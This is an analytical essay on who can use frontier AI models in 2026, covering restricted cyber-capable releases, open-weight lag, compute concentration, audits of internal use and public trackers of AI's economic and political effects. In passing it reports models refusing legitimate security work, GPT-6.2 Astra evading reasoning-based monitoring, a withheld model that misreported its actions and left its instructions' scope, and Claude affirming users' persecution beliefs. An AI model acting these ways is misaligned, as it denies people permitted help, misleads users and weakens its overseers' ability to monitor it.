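Paying customers can still use models close to the strongest in existence, often within weeks of their announcement. But in 2026 the leading American developers began to reserve some dangerous abilities, especially hacking, for organizations they had approved. They have a good safety reason, but a company that wanted power for itself would give the same one, so the restrictions alone are weak evidence for the exclusive-access narrative. Outsiders know least about what developers do with models they haven't released.

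### Four kinds of access

Most people's access to a model is limited to using it through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. This access depends partly on price and on how long a company's staff have the model before the public gets it.

Access to a model without capability restrictions is much rarer. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block such requests. Approved users get a version with fewer of these limits. The simplest measures are the number of approved organizations and how long everyone else waits for the same abilities.

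People who run a model on their own hardware are more independent, because no company can cut them off or read their requests. They can only do this with an open-weight model, so the measure to watch is how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

Finally, it matters whether people know that a model exists, because citizens can't object to how a company or government uses a model they have never heard of. The measure is the time between when a company first uses a model internally and when it discloses the model to somebody outside the company.

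| Kind of access | Measure | Reading in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model | Time from internal use to public release, and price | At least weeks; $8 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Using it without capability restrictions | Number of approved organizations, and the wait for everyone else | About 200 for Claude Mythos Preview in June |
| Running it oneself | Lag of open-weight models | About four months |
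| Knowing that it exists | Time from internal use to disclosure | Unknown for most models |

### The restricted releases of 2026

In April, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it judged the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that nearly 50 organizations got access through a program called Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations from over 15 countries. The new invitees reportedly included Samsung, NATO and the New York Stock Exchange, according to SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release*.

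Anthropic then released its next model in two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (am.ee) explains that they share a base model, but Fable blocks or redirects sensitive questions about hacking, biology and chemistry. The public could use Fable, while Mythos was for vetted defenders and research partners. Their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are also one model with different safeguards. Counting models alone would therefore miss the difference between the AI available to the public and the AI available to approved organizations.

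On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Fable returned worldwide on July 1, with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the method in more than 99% of tests. Mythos 5 returned only to vetted US organizations at first.

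OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 Sol in late June at the government's request. The company gave officials the names of the partners who would get early access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*. The public got the model in July.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI had concluded that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Paying customers could use the model, but OpenAI limited its use for advanced hacking to a small group of testers and planned to add more defenders later through its Daybreak Blue program (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

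Google also released Gemini 4 Argon first to vetted cybersecurity partners, on September 30. Its Fairwind program limited use to approved teams and barred partners from sharing or reselling access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google opened the model to developers and paying users on October 13.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September the company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within the scope of its instructions or at telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17. By then OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access.

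### Cheaper models and a billion users

The price of a given level of ability has fallen, but the best model has not always become cheaper. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in June, cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50 when it replaced Sol, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40. A job that uses a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would have cost $11 on the flagship in June, $20 in September and $16 in November.

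The same job costs $4 on GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper new model. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Sol scored within half a percent of GPT-6.2 Astra on one programming test. Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same job, so cost per completed task is a better measure than price per token. But most such figures come from the developers, who choose the tasks.

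More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, which is strong evidence that access to useful AI is spreading but a poor measure of who can use frontier models. OpenAI offered GPT-6.2 Astra to paying subscribers and API customers. Google excluded free users from Argon in October, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. The number of people who can use the strongest public model would be a better measure, but companies rarely publish it.

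### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. One way to calculate such a lag is:

*lag = date an open-weight model first reaches a score − date any model first reached it*

If a closed model reached a certain score on January 1 and an open-weight model matched it on May 1, the lag would be four months. Scores on standard tests may overstate the abilities of open-weight models if developers have optimized the models for those tests. The calculation usually starts from the closed model's public release. If the company's staff in this example had used the closed model for three months before its release, people who relied on open-weight models would be seven months behind the company.

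Running such a model also takes expensive hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory, so most people would have to rent a server. But many firms can offer the same open-weight model. Although one order switched off Fable 5 around the world, a government can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

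The lag could grow if developers stopped publishing their parameters or lost a cheap way to catch up, such as distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one). OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorized distillation for GPT-6.2, according to the system card (the safety report published with a model) quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These protections make it harder to copy a dangerous model, but they also protect OpenAI's business.

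If open-weight models stay a few months behind the strongest models, a small group couldn't keep an advantage for long unless it used those months very effectively, for example to speed up its own AI research.

### The same model with far more computers

Two organizations can get very different amounts of work from the same model, depending on how much they spend. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, $1,000 buys 25 million output tokens and $1 billion buys 25 trillion. Forethought estimates that AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of human-level AI by 2030 if such AI became as efficient as the human brain. A citizen with one copy would be very unlikely to match their output.

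A few companies already own much of the necessary computing capacity. In 2025, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that companies held about 80% of the computing power in their dataset of AI supercomputers, up from 40% in 2019. About 75% of the total was in the United States and 15% in China. These shares are rough because the dataset covered only a small part of the world's capacity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, at its Stargate site in Texas.

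Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out a lot of the AI computing capacity they own, so ownership overstates how much a few companies keep for themselves. A better measure would be the share of the world's AI computing capacity that one developer can devote to its own projects. This share could jump without anyone building a data center if a cloud company ended its customers' contracts and used the chips itself.

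### Preventing misuse or concentrating power?

The case for restricting access to AI hacking abilities is strong. Within weeks of getting Mythos Preview, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Criminals with the same tool could have found some of them first. Early access gives defenders time to write and install fixes, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026) reports that many were already struggling to keep up.

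Safeguards on public models also sometimes fail. When OpenAI tested Astra with prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, the model refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one prompt in 12. OpenAI has other defenses for when the model doesn't refuse, but it has good reason not to rely on those alone.

But a group that wanted exclusive access would probably start the same way. Forethought expects executives or officials to demand it "on security or productivity grounds". They might be sincere at first and only later discover how useful it is to decide who gets the best tools. Suppose a cautious developer had a 90% chance of restricting hacking abilities and a power-hungry one had a 95% chance (both numbers are invented). Seeing a restriction would then raise the odds that the developer was power-hungry by a factor of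 less than 1.1. The details of a restriction are much more informative.

Who gets approved can help show why a developer is restricting access. A developer that wants to prevent misuse should approve people who defend important systems, including its competitors. The partners in Anthropic's Glasswing include Google and Microsoft, which develop their own models. A developer that wanted an exclusive advantage would be unlikely to help them, though Google's large investment in Anthropic weakens this evidence a little. An approved list limited to the developer's executives and a president's political advisers would be far more worrying.

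It also matters whether approval follows a rule. Anthropic said a successful attack on any Glasswing partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Partners must also meet security requirements. Outsiders can at least compare the list of partners with these criteria, though Anthropic makes the decisions.

By contrast, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the GPT-5.6 preview, according to Cyber Security News. Officials with that power could reward a president's friends or punish his critics, and such favoritism would be hard to prove without a public rule for who gets access. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them.

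The June order against Anthropic looks suspicious because it came only four months after the company's break with the Pentagon. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the government's letter did not detail its concern, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. But the government lifted the order within three weeks and asked OpenAI to limit its own model in the same month, so the order could be explained without a personal grudge. Anthropic did have to agree to cooperate with the government on releasing new models and to report malicious activity, according to a Politico report relayed by The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*. These concessions gave Washington some influence over releases even after the ban ended.

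How long a restriction lasts is another sign of whether access is narrowing. Argon's lasted 13 days. The one on Mythos had lasted more than four months by late August, when Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that customers of its Claude Security product could use the model's abilities too. In June Anthropic had said that a general release would need safeguards "that we have yet to develop". The condition is understandable, but it has no deadline, and Anthropic decides when it is met.

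Competition may settle sooner whether access is narrowing. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Later that month, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had matched Mythos Preview on one hacking test, less than three months after Mythos appeared. If a developer kept an ability restricted long after anyone could get it elsewhere, preventing misuse would no longer be a convincing reason. But it would also have little advantage left over others, so the most worrying case is a long restriction on an ability that nobody else has.

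Even well-meant restrictions disadvantage people outside the approved group. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders complained that frontier models refused legitimate security work, and that in August OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2's even stricter safeguards may block some security research. A small hospital's only security engineer is less likely to get an exemption than a bank's security department.

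The temporary ban on Fable also showed customers abroad how little control they had. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the ban raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips.

### Who checks what developers do in private?

An audit of internal use would reveal more about a developer's motives than any of these details. Internal use starts early. Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when the company announced it, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. OpenAI was discussing Astra's hacking abilities publicly by early August, about four weeks before customers could use the model.

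Withholding a model widens the gap only if somebody keeps using it. It is unclear how much OpenAI's staff used GPT-6.1 Astra after the company withheld it. If they kept using it for research, they had a stronger tool than the public for nearly two months, even though OpenAI withheld it for safety reasons.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. A company trying to extend its lead would have good reason to keep such a model for itself, but OpenAI sold it to the public. This is modest evidence against the view that companies are restricting access to their strongest models, though OpenAI may have a stronger one that it hasn't announced.

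Outside testers mostly examine what members of the public might do with a released model. Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups helped Anthropic test its safeguards for thousands of hours. Those tests couldn't show what Anthropic's own executives might do with an unrestricted version. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. The review was a step toward outside audits, but it covered misbehavior by models, not by the people in charge.

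Companies provide some information themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment, and thezvi describes the internal controls as similar to those for outside users. These controls include monitoring that relies partly on reading the reasoning a model writes down while it works. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded this monitoring better than its predecessor, so even an honest company could miss some of what its models do.

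Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law makes it harder to keep a dangerous model completely secret. But the developers write the summaries, and the state doesn't send inspectors to check them.

A serious audit would track how a company uses its computing capacity. Suppose a company's chips ran for 100 million hours in a quarter, and training, research and customer service used 97 million of them. Auditors should be able to ask who used the other 3 million hours and for what. They would also need a list of everyone who can use models without safeguards, and proof that a chief executive can't switch off logging. Forethought recommends that developers disclose how they use computing capacity and protect their unrestricted models even from senior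 executives.

The US government could do some of this work, because it already sees many models early through a voluntary review. But it is also a customer that wants these models for its armed forces. Giving officials early access makes it harder for a company to gain power in secret, but it also makes it easier for a president to do so. An auditor that answers only to the president would offer little protection against him, so Congress, the courts or a foreign institute would need to see the results too. Forethought wants legislatures to have their own technical experts for this reason.

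### How large a gap would matter by 2030?

Months are a misleading unit for this gap because AI may progress faster in some years than in others. One alternative is to compare the longest tasks that two models can complete, measured by how long those tasks would take a skilled person. If that length doubles at a steady rate, then:

*capability gap = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)*

An eightfold gap in the length of tasks models can handle is a better threshold than a 12-month lag, because the same lag produces a larger gap when AI improves faster. If task length doubles every four months, a 12-month lag means the better model can handle tasks eight times as long. If AI research sped up and the doubling time fell to one month, a three-month lag would produce the same gap.

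The gap would be the strongest evidence for the exclusive-access narrative if it lasted a year, only one developer or government had the stronger model, and no independent auditor could examine how they used it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of seeing all this by 2030 is 30% under the exclusive-access narrative and 3% under continuity. Such a gap would then favor exclusive access by 10 to 1, but its absence would favor continuity by only about 1.4 to 1.

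| Reading by 2030 | Favors exclusive access | Favors continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the strongest model in use and the best public one | Eightfold or more for at least a year | Usually twofold or less |
| Organizations with unrestricted use | Fewer than ten, which one company or official chooses | Hundreds, including rivals, under a public rule |
| Open-weight lag | More than two years, or no new open-weight models near the frontier | Less than a year |
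| Computing capacity for one developer's own projects | More than half the world's total | Less than a quarter |
| Audits of internal use | None, or only by people who answer to the users | Independent inspectors can see the logs and publish their findings |

The absence of a gap means little unless someone can measure it. A company could keep a stronger model secret while releasing weaker ones on schedule and at falling prices, and the first three rows of the table would look normal. If developers still face no independent audits of internal use in 2030, the lack of a visible gap should reassure people less than the 1.4 to 1 ratio suggests.

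## What do public trackers measure, and what do they miss?

Public trackers show roughly how many firms use AI and how the mix of jobs is changing, but none of them measures whether ordinary people can still win concessions. The most frequently updated trackers cover businesses and chatbots, while the best-known data on how governments treat their citizens come out once a year and rely heavily on expert opinion.

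### Five trackers

The quickest official figures come from the US Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). Four other trackers cover what people use AI for, which jobs they hold, how AI is developing, and how well democratic institutions work.

| Tracker | Who runs it | What it covers | How often | Typical delay |
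|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | US Census Bureau | Firms that report using AI | Every two weeks | Days |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Anthropic | Tasks people give to Claude | Every few months | About two months |
| Labor-market tracker | Yale Budget Lab | Changes in the mix of occupations | Monthly data, less regular updates | A month or more |
| AI Index | Stanford University | Research, investment, test scores, laws and opinion | Every spring | 3 to 15 months |
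| V-Dem | University of Gothenburg, Sweden | Experts' ratings of political institutions | Every March | 2 to 14 months |

For its Economic Index, Anthropic samples conversations with Claude and uses a Claude model to match each one to a task on the US government's list of tasks by occupation. It also separates conversations in which users hand over a task from those in which they work on it with Claude. In the September 2025 edition, users handed over the task in 77% of business use through the API, compared with about half of conversations in the app.

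The index measures AI doing people's work more directly than the other trackers do, but it leaves out people who use rivals' models. If Anthropic won a large group of programmers from a competitor, the share of delegated tasks might jump even though nobody had changed how they worked. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people read its figures, as does Data Center Watch, which sells data on the disputes it counts.

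The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, uses a monthly government survey of about 60,000 households. Its main measure is a dissimilarity index:

*dissimilarity = ½ × the sum, over all occupations, of |share of workers now − share at the start|*

Suppose 40% of workers are clerks and 60% are nurses, and three years later the shares are 35% and 65%. The index is ½ × (5 + 5), or 5%, which is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. In October 2025 the Lab reported that the mix had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than in the early years of the internet, and that some of the change had begun before ChatGPT. This is evidence against a sudden upheaval. But the index would be zero if employers cut every occupation by 10%, and it would also miss clerks who kept their jobs but no longer dared to ask for a raise.

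Stanford's AI Index compiles other people's data, so it repeats any errors in them. A number that appears in both the AI Index and the original survey is only one piece of evidence. AI companies have helped fund the report, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has sat on its steering committee. These ties might influence which figures the editors think matter, though they don't make the figures wrong.

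Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) asks thousands of experts to rate their countries' institutions, usually with at least five experts per question. A statistical model adjusts for differences in how strictly experts rate and calculates a margin of error. One question asks how often the government complies with important high-court decisions it disagrees with, which comes very close to measuring citizen leverage.

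News coverage may influence how experts rate democracy. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little sign of a global decline in democracy while expert ratings were falling. Growing pessimism among experts might explain part of the fall. V-Dem's researchers dispute this, partly because a leader can weaken a democracy in ways that simple counts miss. But if stories about AI and tyranny become common, some experts may lower their countries' ratings because of what they have read, without having observed any loss of leverage themselves.

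### How a new question nearly doubled AI use

Until October 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. By that definition, use rose from 4.6% of firms at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to EIG, a US think tank. In November the Bureau began asking whether a firm used AI in "any of its business functions", and the figure rose to 17.3%.

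At its earlier pace, AI use would have grown by only about half a percentage point in those two months. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new wording, which let firms report AI they used for marketing, administration or finance. In the European Union, only about 21% of firms that use AI use it in production.

The St. Louis Fed's economists also estimated how much the old question had missed. In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is about five times the share using it in production. If the same ratio held in the United States, the true rate in early 2025 would have been 34%, compared with the Census figure of 7%. With the new question, the Census figure has reached only about half that estimate. One likely reason is that the European survey lists eight specific technologies, which may remind managers of software they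 don't think of as AI.

A third wording could therefore cause another jump. In September 2026 the Bureau sought comments on further changes to the survey, including questions about AI's economic effects, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). The cleanest way to link an old question to a new one is to give each to a random half of the same firms for a few months.

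The 2025 government shutdown made the break worse. The Bureau collected no data between October 6 and November 16, and it published the last results from the old question on November 20, six weeks late. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used those results to estimate that the share of Americans using AI at work, weighted by employment, had slipped to 11%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 working paper by Kathryn Bonney and co-authors, used the new question and found that firms with 32% of employment were using AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Anyone who charted those two figures together would think AI use had almost tripled within months.

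The rate has been steadier since then. From December 2025 to May 2026 it stayed between 17% and 20%, and it was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Managers' plans have predicted later use fairly well. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that at the beginning of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and about that many were using it by the end of June. More than 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, slightly more than the share the survey had found using it by May.

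Even if the wording of the Census Bureau's survey question stayed the same, we would learn little about leverage from the answers. A firm that writes advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its claims department. Answering is voluntary, and the Bureau adjusts for firms' state, industry and size but can't adjust for managers who reply because they are enthusiastic about AI. The survey excludes public administration, so it can't show whether governments are replacing officials with AI.

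### The measurements Kulveit and co-authors want

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) propose a much broader set of measurements in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They admit that these are difficult to make because we have no outside reference point for how well an economy or a state serves people. The table pairs their main proposals with the closest data available.

| Proposed metric | Closest existing data |
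|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Sales of AI companies and investment in software |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | No regular public series |
| Spending by AI without human supervision | No regular public series, though payment companies hold some records |
| Share of widely consumed content made by AI | Counts by a few platforms |
| How common and how deep human-AI relationships are | Occasional surveys and studies of chatbot conversations |
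| Complexity of legislation | Separate academic studies |
| Role of AI in courts, policy and security | Lists of AI uses that US civilian agencies publish |
| Effectiveness of democratic mechanisms | V-Dem, in part |

No national statistics office appears to publish AI's share of GDP as Kulveit and colleagues define it, with AI as a category separate from labor and capital. That share would also depend on how we measure AI's contribution. Suppose an insurer replaces claims staff who cost $50 million a year with an AI service that costs $10 million. The AI company's sales rise by $10 million and the insurer's profits by $40 million. AI's contribution is $10 million if we count what AI companies sell, but $50 million if we value the AI's work at what the staff cost.

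The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for GDP, recommends listing AI separately within software. Most countries will probably not apply it until about 2029 or 2030, and the new item will measure investment in AI rather than the work AI does.

Counting what AI produces can also be misleading, which is why Kulveit and colleagues specify *widely consumed* content. Deezer, a music-streaming service, said in late 2025 that fully AI-generated tracks made up about a third of the tracks it received each day but only about 0.5% of streams.

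The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms matters most for citizen leverage. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared what Americans of different incomes wanted with what the government did on 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. They found that policy followed the preferences of the rich and of organized interests, while average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics replied that the rich and the middle class agreed about most of the proposals, which makes it hard to tell whose preferences shaped policy. Regular measurements of this kind would be valuable as a baseline. If ordinary Americans already had little influence in 1990, finding that they have little in 2030 would not be evidence that AI had reduced it.

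### Chatbot users and members of parliament

Two large studies from 2026 measure things that are easy to confuse with citizen leverage. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might leave people with false beliefs, with moral judgments that weren't really their own, or with actions that went against their values. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

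Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, Claude assured users they were victims of elaborate persecution. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

When events are this rare, small rating errors matter a lot. The 0.076% amounts to 1,140 conversations. If the model had wrongly rated one in 3,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 500 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. When Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level of each other, but that measure counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one. Anthropic employees led the study and Anthropic's models did the rating. The results don't flatter the company, though, since users gave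 a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that put them at risk.

None of this measures bargaining power. A man who lets Claude write every message to his girlfriend can still go on strike. A dockworker has little leverage if a machine can unload the ship, however accurate his beliefs are. Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction, describing the loss of influence discussed in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent and structural. But the two could be connected. In one of their examples, a busy person who wants to protect a forest asks an AI to draft a comment for a public consultation, and the draft fails to express that view. If many people submitted drafts like this, officials would have a less accurate idea of what citizens wanted.

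In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and searched them in many languages for AI-related terms. A Gemini model then picked out 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work. In 97.8% of test cases, the model and a human coder agreed on whether a speech was relevant.

The share of speeches that connected AI or related technology with work roughly tripled, from about 0.2% in 2023 to about 0.6% by early 2026. Over that period, the share of speeches mentioning the technology at all rose from about 1.06% to 1.70%, and the share of those that connected it with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Of the responses politicians proposed, 55.2% were about encouraging or investing in AI, 21.8% about regulating or restricting it, 20.6% about training, and only 2.3% about compensation, such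 as unemployment benefits or a basic income. Radical-left parties were the clearest supporters of restrictions. Radical-right parties mostly promoted AI, even though earlier research found that workers threatened by automation are more likely to support these parties.

The 2.3% fits the continuity baseline, which also predicts little talk of compensation because few people had clearly lost their jobs to AI by then. It therefore isn't a sign that politicians no longer need to placate workers. Chueri and Törnberg point out that speeches don't directly measure enacted policy. A country can support displaced workers through its existing unemployment insurance without anyone in parliament mentioning AI, and a minister can speak often about workers without conceding anything. The paper's figures will be more useful as a starting point for later comparisons. If AI put millions of people out of work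 and compensation still made up only 2% of the responses, continuity would be a much less plausible explanation.

### Where the trackers are blind

None of the five trackers includes the use of unreleased models by AI companies' staff. Anthropic could partly fix this by publishing the same task breakdown for its employees that it publishes for its customers.

Classified purchases are a bigger problem for tracking the automated-force narrative. US civilian agencies list their uses of AI, but intelligence agencies and the Pentagon don't have to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a contract for robots answering only to the president has a 40% chance of existing under automated force and a 4% chance under continuity. Failing to find one would favor continuity by 1.6 to 1 if all such contracts were public, but by only about 1.2 to 1 if half were secret.

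Most trackers, like NAVCO, also miss concessions that people win by threat alone.

Data are poorest in many of the countries where citizens have the least protection. Chueri and Törnberg could study only parliaments with usable records of individual speeches, so their 33 countries don't include China or any Gulf monarchy, and only two are in Africa. South Korea is also absent, although it is the best current test of the rentier-state narrative. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so its index can't measure how people there use AI. V-Dem covers nearly every country, but experts have less information about closed dictatorships.

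The most damaging gap is that the trackers don't link economic data to political data. The Yale figures describe the American workforce each month, and V-Dem scores each country once a year, so together they can't show whether a government treated a region worse after its workers lost bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking such interactions between the economy and politics, including the use of AI in lobbying. V-Dem will publish only four more years of data by March 2030, too few to separate AI's influence on one country from that of an unusual president.

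### Three series worth starting

Researchers could fill some of these gaps with records that mostly exist already. A series on union contracts would put into practice the earlier idea of following each large contract as it expires, whether or not workers strike. US law generally requires a union or employer that wants to change an expiring contract to notify the federal mediation service, which provides a list of cases. Researchers would then ask both sides for the figures and publish the results twice a year:

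*concession = final raise per year − raise per year in the employer's first offer*

*bargaining gap = average concession in jobs that are hard to automate − average concession in jobs that AI can do*

The dockworkers' strike won about 12 percentage points more over six years than the offer made before the walkout, a concession of two points a year. Boeing's machinists ended up with slightly less per year than they had been offered before their strike. If the bargaining gap widened for several years, that would suggest AI was weakening the workers it could replace. Few American programmers belong to unions, so researchers should also compile the series in a country such as Sweden, where collective agreements cover nearly 90% of employees.

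A yearly series on government decisions would cover the officials whom the Census survey leaves out. Agencies that award benefits, issue fines or grant visas would report:

*unreviewed share = decisions that no official reviewed ÷ all decisions*

European agencies should already have much of this information, because EU law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects. Even simple software can do serious harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated income calculations to send unlawful debt notices to hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. An official who approves 500 recommendations a day is hardly reviewing them, so agencies should also publish how often officials overrule the software.

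The third series would connect economic change with political response. At the start of each year, researchers would choose a few hundred proposals before US state legislatures and use polls to estimate whether most people in each state supported them. Two years later they would calculate:

*responsiveness = share of majority-backed proposals adopted − share of majority-opposed proposals adopted*

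If a state adopted 30% of the proposals that most residents supported and 12% of those they opposed, its responsiveness would be 18 points. Researchers could then check whether responsiveness had fallen most in the states where wages' share of tax revenue had fallen most. This pattern would be evidence for the rentier-state narrative, especially if responsiveness had not fallen in states that lost just as many jobs but still relied on wage taxes. Old polls could provide a baseline from before ChatGPT. A project that chose its first proposals in January 2027 would have results in early 2029, and only one more set before the end of 2030.
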